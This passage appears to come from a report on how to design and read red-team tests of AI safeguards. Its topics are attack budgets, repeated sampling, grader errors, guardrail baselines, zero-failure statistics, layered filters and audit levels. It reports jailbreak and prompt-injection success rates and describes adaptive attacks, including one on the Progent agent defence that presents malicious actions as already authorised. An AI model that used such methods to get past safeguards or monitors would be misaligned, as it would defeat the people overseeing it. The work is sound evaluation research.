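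Testers should choose the number of attack attempts before they start, because more attempts usually produce more successes, and someone who chooses the number afterwards can choose which success rate to report. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Repetition alone can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a successful attack for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% against the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so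 neither figure is a good measure of danger. But a new attack that can't beat repetition adds nothing to a test, and including repetition requires only more queries.

Two systems with the same average success rate can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose that 20% of requests always succeed against the first system and the rest never do. Trying each request fifty times will still give a success rate of 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt against the second system, fifty attempts per request will almost certainly produce at least one success for every request. Testers therefore need to log every attempt separately. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked this detail.

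A stopping rule prevents a developer from ending the test while the results look good, and attackers from quietly continuing until something works. The rule might limit each attacker to 40 hours, or end the test once someone finds a universal jailbreak. Publishing the time of each success is also useful, because if half of them came in the last few hours, a longer test would probably have found more.

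For chatbots, the budget includes the length of the conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) draws on the company's experience to warn about single-prompt tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its explanation that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". According to Business Standard, Anthropic has one model play a user who reacts to the tested model's answers, and fails the whole conversation if any answer is inappropriate.

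The Cisco study by Conley and Chang supports the warning, since its single-prompt and multi-turn tests ranked the models differently. But a simulated user who reacts to answers is an adaptive attacker only if it looks for weaknesses in the defence, rather than just following a story about a suspicious customer.

It is sensible to fail a conversation for one bad answer, since one can be enough to cause harm, but longer conversations will then fail more often. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being bad, about 10% of five-turn conversations will fail, compared with 33% of twenty-turn conversations. *CompanionSafe* therefore fixes four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and generates 1,300 new conversations at each.

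The success rule should also cover responses that neither clearly flag a prompt nor clearly pass it. Two of the guardrails Young tested sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so presumably got no clear verdict. The guardrail stops half of the harmful prompts if the product lets those unclear cases through, and nearly nine in ten if it blocks them, so the testers have to decide in advance how to count them.

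### Checking the automated grader

Language models usually grade the attacks, and they will mark some failed attacks as successes. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success is worse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that a model may try to help but give an incomplete or technically useless answer.

A grader's false positives inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader flags nine of them but also flags 3% of the failures. It will report about 39 successes, of which 30 are false, so the defence will look about four times worse than it is. An expert can read all 39 flagged responses in an afternoon and remove the false positives.

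Graders also miss successful attacks. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that marks a response as safe because it contains a warning, although harmful information follows. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the attacks reported as failures. A second automated grader may not help much, since *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that safety judges share a blind spot. The paper argues for audits that don't rely on them. Two people labeled 200 responses for the study.

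The reviewers' sample for checking the grader should include every combination of system and attack method that the report will compare, because the grader's accuracy can vary with both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce more rambling, invented answers, which some graders count as successes.

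For agents, testers can often avoid the problem by checking what happened, such as whether the simulated bank account sent the money. Narisetty and colleagues used such a check, and confirmed that its success count fell when they switched the defence on. This guards against reading the scale backwards.

### Baselines and credit for refusals

When a model has a guardrail in front of it, either the guardrail can block a request or the model can decline to answer. Most published results include both kinds of refusal in the guardrail's score.

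Zhang and colleagues separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's by counting how often the guardrail's fixed refusal message appeared. The model never sees a blocked request, so no refusal is counted twice. They used stored responses and needed no new data. The table shows their results for WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 requests in each test.

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
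|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about the first two situations, but only a tester's mistake produces the third. Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting the data, so they registered two predictions and checked them on 20 new combinations of settings, where both held. Another registered prediction, about why extra information helped ECSO, was wrong, which they might never have noticed if they had explained the results afterwards.

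The share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, since the model might have refused the same requests without it. Measuring that requires an undefended baseline, obtained by running the same attacks on the same model with the guardrail switched off. WildGuard reduced the success rate of encoded attacks by 9 to 20 points when it was given the encoded text the attacker had sent, but by an apparent 38 to 59 points when it was given the original requests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic separates observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a change altered its behaviour. The claim that a safeguard works is causal, so testing only the defended system can't establish it.

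A positive control tests the attackers' ability by having them attack a system known to be vulnerable, such as an older version of the product that people have already broken. If they can't break it, their failure to break the new version is weak evidence of safety.

Testers also need harmless requests, because a system can stop every attack by refusing everything. The combination with the best safety score in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

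### Using people as well as programs

Automated attackers are cheap and can run continuously, and testers can rerun them on the next version. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that look for misbehaviour by changing a model's task or surroundings, observing what the model does and adapting the next attempt. Human attackers are still worth paying for, because in the work by Nasr and colleagues they succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed.

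Some of the human testers should come from outside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system. Someone who helped build a defence may share its designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like. Testers should report the human and automated results separately, with the hours each person spent, because a pooled rate would mostly reflect whichever method made more attempts.

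### Attacking again after a fix

When attackers succeed, the developer will want to see how, and once it does, those attacks are no longer held out. The developer can add them to a permanent set and rerun them on every new version, as OpenAI does with the problems its auditing agents find. This is a good way to notice if an old flaw returns, but it can't show that the fix works against other attacks.

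To retest a defence after a fix, the testers need fresh attacks from families that the defence team still hasn't seen, and attackers who can study the fixed version. A team with nine families might let the defence team study three, use three in the first test and save three for the second. The attackers should get the same budget both times, because a smaller budget in the second test would make the fix look better than it is.

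Comparing old and fresh attacks on the fixed version shows what the fix achieved. If both now fail more often, the defence has probably improved. If the old attacks fail but the fresh ones work as often as before, the fix hasn't made the system harder to attack in general. If the system also refuses more harmless requests, attacks may be failing because it has become more reluctant to help anyone.

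Each round uses up some of the held-out attack families, and inventing new ones is slow. A developer who releases a new version every few weeks probably can't repeat the full test each time, so some versions will have results only from older attacks. Safety claims about those versions should get the lower grade that this evidence supports.

### A small test of an agent defence

Some defences restrict what an agent may do, whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues argue that such defences still lack a standard, independent adaptive test, and propose a protocol for one. The attacker knows the rules and may use optimised text, forge the apparent source of information, trick users into approving an action or look for indirect leaks. Testers record how often the agent takes a forbidden action, how many ordinary tasks it still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how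 much computing the defence uses.

They then carried out a small part of this protocol on a single graphics processor. They tested Progent, a defence that checks each use of a tool against a set of permissions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks from each of three simulated workplaces and repeated everything three times. A language model can update Progent's permissions as the agent works. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as routine and already authorised.

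| Simulated workplace | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

The office workspace adds nothing to the comparison, because the attack never worked there even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues read a record of one task there and found that the agent had seen the planted instruction and ignored it. Without this workspace, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent's relative effect is the same, but the remaining risk is 50% higher than in the published averages.

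The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, which could mean that Progent is strong or that the attack is weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey it. Running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent as well could have settled this. If the attack had also done badly there, its failure against Progent would be little evidence that Progent is strong. Any test that compares two attacks should run each attack with and without the defence.

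With Progent, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks under attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%), and each task took about fifteen times as many calls to a language model.

The result falls just short of "measured under held-out adaptive attack" on the working scale. Narisetty and colleagues designed their attack for this defence, but don't report trying to revise the attack after it failed. They present the study as preliminary, and say it is consistent with such defences being harder to break but doesn't establish that they are.

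A small team can do better than this with little extra work, mostly by narrowing the claim. It could test one product and one kind of harm, run the undefended baseline first and drop any scenario in which no attack works. It could then spend most of its hours revising two or three attacks from a single held-out family, and read every reported success by hand. It could also separate the guardrail's refusals from the model's using only the stored responses. The team could then claim that named people, with stated access and perhaps 30 hours, failed to break the product in one particular way. That is more than many system cards provide, though it wouldn't show that the product resists attackers in general.

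## Calculating what a test without failures supports

Suppose that the small team's 30 hours end without a successful attack, or that a model refuses all 520 prompts in a benchmark. Both are null results, meaning that nobody observed a failure. Developers tend to report such a result as 0%, although no finite test can establish a failure rate of zero. The contribution of Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is to calculate which safety claims a null result can support, given the size of the test. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the central bound comes from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

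### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of some population of prompts, and testers draw *n* prompts from that population at random. The model passes each prompt with probability 1 − *p*. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

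The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, it gives 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. The usual textbook margin of error is useless here because it would be zero.

The same equation gives the number of clean prompts needed to rule out a failure rate *p*: *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean prompts, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. Kaur uses "the probability of false certification" for the chance that a system with failure rate *p* gets a clean result. This probability can be high for a system that is quite robust but far from perfect. In the benchmark that Schneier quotes, a single prompt injection succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude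 Opus 5. At that rate, about 35% of tests with 520 independent attempts would find no failures.

Even when a test falsely certifies fewer than 5% of unsafe models, half of the models it certifies can be unsafe. Suppose 95 of 100 models fail on 1% of prompts and the other five never fail. A test with 299 prompts would pass about five of the unsafe models and all five of the safe ones, so about half of the certified models would be unsafe. Interpreting a clean result therefore also requires a prior estimate of how likely the model is to be unsafe.

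### Likelihood ratios and the claims ladder

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift that view. For a clean result, it is the chance of seeing no failures if the system has an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ, divided by the chance if it has an acceptable rate *p*ₛ:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a Λ close to zero means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

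Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because, by Kaur's account, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of about 0.07, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, failures are rare enough that 520 clean prompts would be unsurprising at either rate. The ratio is then 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

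To make the odds shift by a factor *k*, the ratio has to be 1/*k* or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of prompts:

*n* ≥ ln *k* / ln[(1 − *p*ₛ)/(1 − *p*ᵤ)] ≈ ln *k* / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

To shift the odds tenfold from a failure rate of 1% towards one of 0.5%, a test without failures needs about 460 prompts by the approximation (2.3/0.005) and 458 by the exact calculation. Kaur arranges such results into a "claims ladder", and the table reproduces part of it.

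| What a clean result would support | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift twofold towards half that rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system at the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A benchmark with 520 prompts supports the first three claims in the first column and none in the other two. For a failure rate of 0.001%, even a twofold shift would take 138,629 prompts, which exceeds Kaur's practical limit of 100,000. In such cases, Kaur recommends that developers say that a benchmark can't certify the system and rely on other kinds of evidence.

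These numbers depend heavily on the two failure rates being compared. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate is a system that never fails, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 230 prompts instead of 458. If the alternative is a rate only 10% lower (0.9%), it takes about 2,300. A developer who quotes a likelihood ratio should therefore state both rates.

The required shift in the odds depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, someone who starts with even odds should require a hundredfold shift. Someone who starts with odds of danger of one to ten could accept a tenfold shift.

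It also helps to know which column applies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons, using attacks that Gray Swan collects in public competitions. Its November 2026 estimates are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, a test with 520 independent attempts would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding no failures. If a developer reported no failures in such a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most likely explanation would be that its attacks were weaker than Gray Swan's. The failure rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, so failures in response to plain requests may be much rarer and belong in the columns further right.

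Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, it is about 1.4 times as strong, but both results favour the lower rate. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times, so even one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. With 520 prompts, a single failure favours the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs such a failure if the elevated rate is also above about 0.13%. At lower rates the failure is the stronger evidence, though it can at most double the odds of the elevated rate.

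### Adaptive campaigns as trials

An adaptive attacker's prompts aren't independent, so these sample sizes don't apply to them. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, revising each in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur warns that evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

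In UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test counts as one successful campaign, however many prompts the testers sent, and would have counted as one failed campaign if they had found nothing.

A failed attack campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is safe, meaning that its level of risk is acceptable. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe system (*q*₁) and against a safe one (*q*₀). Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). The table shows this calculation for Kaur's examples, starting from a 50% probability that the system is unsafe.

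| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Failed campaigns | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | about 1/8 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 | 50% |

In the first row, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. When the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than that one. An attack might succeed against 85% of safe systems because the testers count trivial answers as successes, or because it extracts only harmless information. The attack's success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in every row, so a reader given only that figure couldn't work out how much evidence a failed campaign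 provides.

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the method, and real ones are hard to measure. Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the campaign against a positive control, but campaigns are expensive and few teams will run many. If they break the control in three campaigns out of three, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on *q*₁ of 0.05^(1/3), or only 37%. With *q*₀ at 10%, a failed campaign against the real target could then multiply the odds by as much as 0.7, which is hardly any evidence. Showing that *q*₁ is at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29.

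Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough. If no such system is available, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on *q*₀, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

### Effective sample size

Even in a fixed benchmark, the prompts are seldom independent. Authors often write many variants of one template, and testers often send each prompt several times. If a model refuses the first variant, it will probably refuse the next as well, so the second refusal adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

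effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts count as about 153. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the adjustment grows with the correlation. If the trials in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

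Measured correlations can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, gave four models the same 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective sample of 407. The study was not about safety, but many safety tests repeat their prompts in the same way.

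The commissioned test of Auto Mode had 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, finding no failures would put the failure rate below 0.42%. With a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios, the effective sample would be about 379 and the bound about 0.8%. The true correlation is unknown and can't be estimated from this result, because every attempt had the same outcome. The safe course is to count only the 72 scenarios, which gives a bound of 4.1%, about ten times the bound from 720 independent attempts. The 4.1% bound holds whatever the correlation within scenarios, provided the scenarios themselves are independent.

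Using an effective sample size in the rule of three gives only a rough estimate, since the rule assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends also reporting an interval from a model that includes the grouping. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with grouped questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the grouping contained the true value as often as they should have across different sample sizes.

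Published figures often leave out the information readers need to make any correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

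### Multiplying the pass rates of layered safeguards

Developers often put several safeguards around a model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that both together miss 1% of 1%, or one attack in 10,000. That is right only if their mistakes are independent. In general, if the filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their mistakes have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is:

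*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If the two filters' misses have a correlation of just 0.1, together they miss 0.11% of attacks, eleven times the rate found by multiplying their individual miss rates. The second filter still stops about nine in ten of the attacks that the first one misses, but it helps much less than it appeared to.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this effect in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model, and attacked them with an automated search that recombined fluent sentences. A guard model, which classifies prompts and responses, provided almost all the protection. Attacks succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests against the undefended model and 3% with the guard alone. With all seven safeguards, they succeeded on about 2%, which left too few successes to compare predictions. Alotaibi and Ahmed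 therefore tested the other six safeguards without the guard.

Each of those six layers alone let attacks succeed on 65% to 75% of requests. Multiplying the six rates predicts a success rate of about 14% for the stack. The product is too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, which multiplication counts six times. A more careful prediction was 47%, the share of requests on which attacks had beaten every layer separately. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, they succeeded on 57%. The best single layer had allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven points.

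They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily. The careful prediction for the six layers was again too low, this time by a larger factor. It was 1.3%, and the measured rate was 6.3%.

The evidence suggests that the correlation comes more from the requests themselves than from safeguards working in similar ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly against undefended Vicuna, and the sets of requests on which it succeeded had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers. Choosing safeguards that look different therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different requests.

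Safeguards can also interfere with one another. The researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

The guard's 3% pass rate depended on the attacker. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% of attacks got past the guard, although this second attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. A developer who took each layer's pass rate from a different published test would be combining rates for different attackers, and the formula above doesn't apply in that case.

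The study covers two small open models and single-message attacks, so its percentages won't carry over to commercial products. But independence is no more likely by default in a larger product, and a developer who relies on multiplication should test for independence by attacking the whole stack.

### Average failure and the worst case

Every bound so far has been on the average failure rate over the population that the testers sampled, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference, and its random search suits the rule of three unusually well. None of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques was a universal jailbreak. If the draw was uniform, at most about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist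 despite this result.

FAR.AI calls its own null result "not a certificate of safety" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this search above $14,200 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost is a useful way to express the bound, but it applies only to someone who searches in the same way. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that UK AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, perhaps in an earlier build.

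A clean result may not carry over to another way of using the same model. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the attack's success rate there is below about 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Model settings can also change the success rate. Help Net Security reports that in the Cisco study, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and turning on its reasoning mode cut that roughly in half.

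Attackers can also send the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When they sampled one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

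Some of that increase may come from the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but their results on rewording are harder to explain by judge error. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries. One of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that rate to 19%. A tester who chose the original wording could have sampled thousands of answers without seeing a harmful one.

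More attempts raise the success rate more slowly than they would if attempts were independent, because some targets are much harder than others. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time per attempt. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a measured rate of 63%.

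*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern by giving each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly *C* × *N*^(−α), where *C* and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. If Opus 4.5 follows the same pattern, the rise in its attack success rate from 33.6% after ten attempts to 63% after a hundred implies about 79% after a thousand, though this is a rough guess based on only two published points.

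The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, simple alterations to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack with one attempt but better with fifteen. Their method requires some successful attacks, so it helps little when a test has found none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test in which no answer was harmful. The method measures the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful output, which may be tiny but not zero, rather than recording only whether it did. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the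 larger set comes from the same population as the test prompts, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt.

Another technique reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's, and the weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, which would take ten to twenty times as many samples from the original model.

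The required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/*p*, and Kaur says that the limits in the claims ladder would change if adaptive methods could do better when harm is rare. Angell and colleagues show that far fewer samples can be enough, but they don't establish how the number grows as failures become rarer still. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and estimates the risk of one given prompt at a time. A developer could use it to measure a risk when a benchmark finds no failures, but it wouldn't find the prompt that an attacker will think of.

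### Whether surviving an attack counts as evidence

Nasr and colleagues, who broke all twelve defences they tested, hold that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Kaur argues that one can calculate how much evidence a null result provides, and calls it an overcorrection to consider safety benchmarks worthless.

The two positions mostly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues ask whether any attack would work for an adversary with plenty of resources, while Kaur's more encouraging results concern how often a particular procedure finds a failure. Kaur also gives a benchmark run without failures almost no weight as evidence for a claim very similar to the one Nasr and colleagues examine, that a model can't produce some output however anyone prompts it. A model that could produce the output,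 but rarely does, would probably pass anyway, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. A single success that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence against the claim.

They also agree that a failed attack is more informative the harder testers try to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues want testers to try as hard as possible, which in Kaur's terms means raising *q*₁. The fixed template never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search went on to beat them 71% and 89% of the time, so the template's failure was very weak evidence that they were secure. If a thirteenth defence survived the search, that would be stronger evidence.

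The remaining disagreement is about how much more. Kaur's formula needs the chance that the search would succeed against this defence if it were weak. The search's record against the other twelve defences is only a rough guide to that chance, since a new defence may have a new kind of weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore seem right to be wary here, and giving a precise likelihood ratio for a single failed campaign would usually be false precision. The ratio is much more trustworthy when testers draw cases at random from a known population, as in tests of ordinary use or FAR.AI's random search.

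Even then, the bound covers only the kind of cases the testers drew. A test with no failures on 100,000 independent fixed prompts would put the failure rate for such prompts below 0.003%, but the claim would still be graded "measured on known attacks".

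## Independent checking and access to the evidence

The calculations for a test without failures assume the reported numbers are accurate. They can't show whether the developer tested the version it sells, left other tests unreported or made a mistake in its software. To judge that, a reader needs to know who checked the result and what evidence they could see.

This information should appear beside the grade, not as part of it. On the working scale, only the top grade depends on who did the testing. A single score for strength and independence would let an outside firm's involvement make up for weak attacks. Three results from Auto Mode and Gemini show that strength and independence don't always go together.

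| Result | Attacks | Who tested | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 720 attempts succeeded against Auto Mode | Fixed | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded in up to 94.6% of trials | Adaptive | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Ten of 15 attempts hijacked Claude Code | Adaptive | Rehberger, without Anthropic's help | Rehberger |

Google DeepMind tested its own model, but it had no reason to invent such a bad result. If it had reported no successful attacks, the lack of an outside check would matter much more. Independence also comes in degrees, since an outside firm such as Trajectory Labs may be working for the developer.

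### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for these degrees. In its audits, outsiders use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence such an audit can give. Each level includes all the access from the levels before it.

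| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Months at least | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
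| AAL-3, high | All of the company's activities | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including possible hidden projects | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Continuous | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

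An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but can't tell whether staff do what the company's documents describe. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations and examine how staff made decisions, so they can catch a developer that published only its favourable results. The two higher levels exist mainly because neither of these is likely to expose deliberate fraud.

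Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. For the companies closest to the front, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. When they wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the peak of existing practice. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and thought that these might become possible in early and late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, run from $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, through about $1 million or more for AAL-2, to several million dollars a year for the higher levels. (Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain business from the proposal.)

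An AAL doesn't measure how hard anyone attacked the system. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer ran a weak test exactly as described, and the claim would still be graded "measured on known attacks". But access makes better tests possible. For example, an auditor who can switch off the safety classifiers can run the undefended baseline, which someone with an ordinary account usually can't.

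### The three disclosure tiers

Whether other people can check a claim also depends on who may see the evidence. Under the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues for NeurIPS, authors would assign each claim in their inventory to one of three tiers:

- **Public:** anyone can get the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and rerun the test. The evidence gives the claim full support.
- **Controlled:** publication would create a real risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material instead. The public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions. The evidence gives strong but qualified support.
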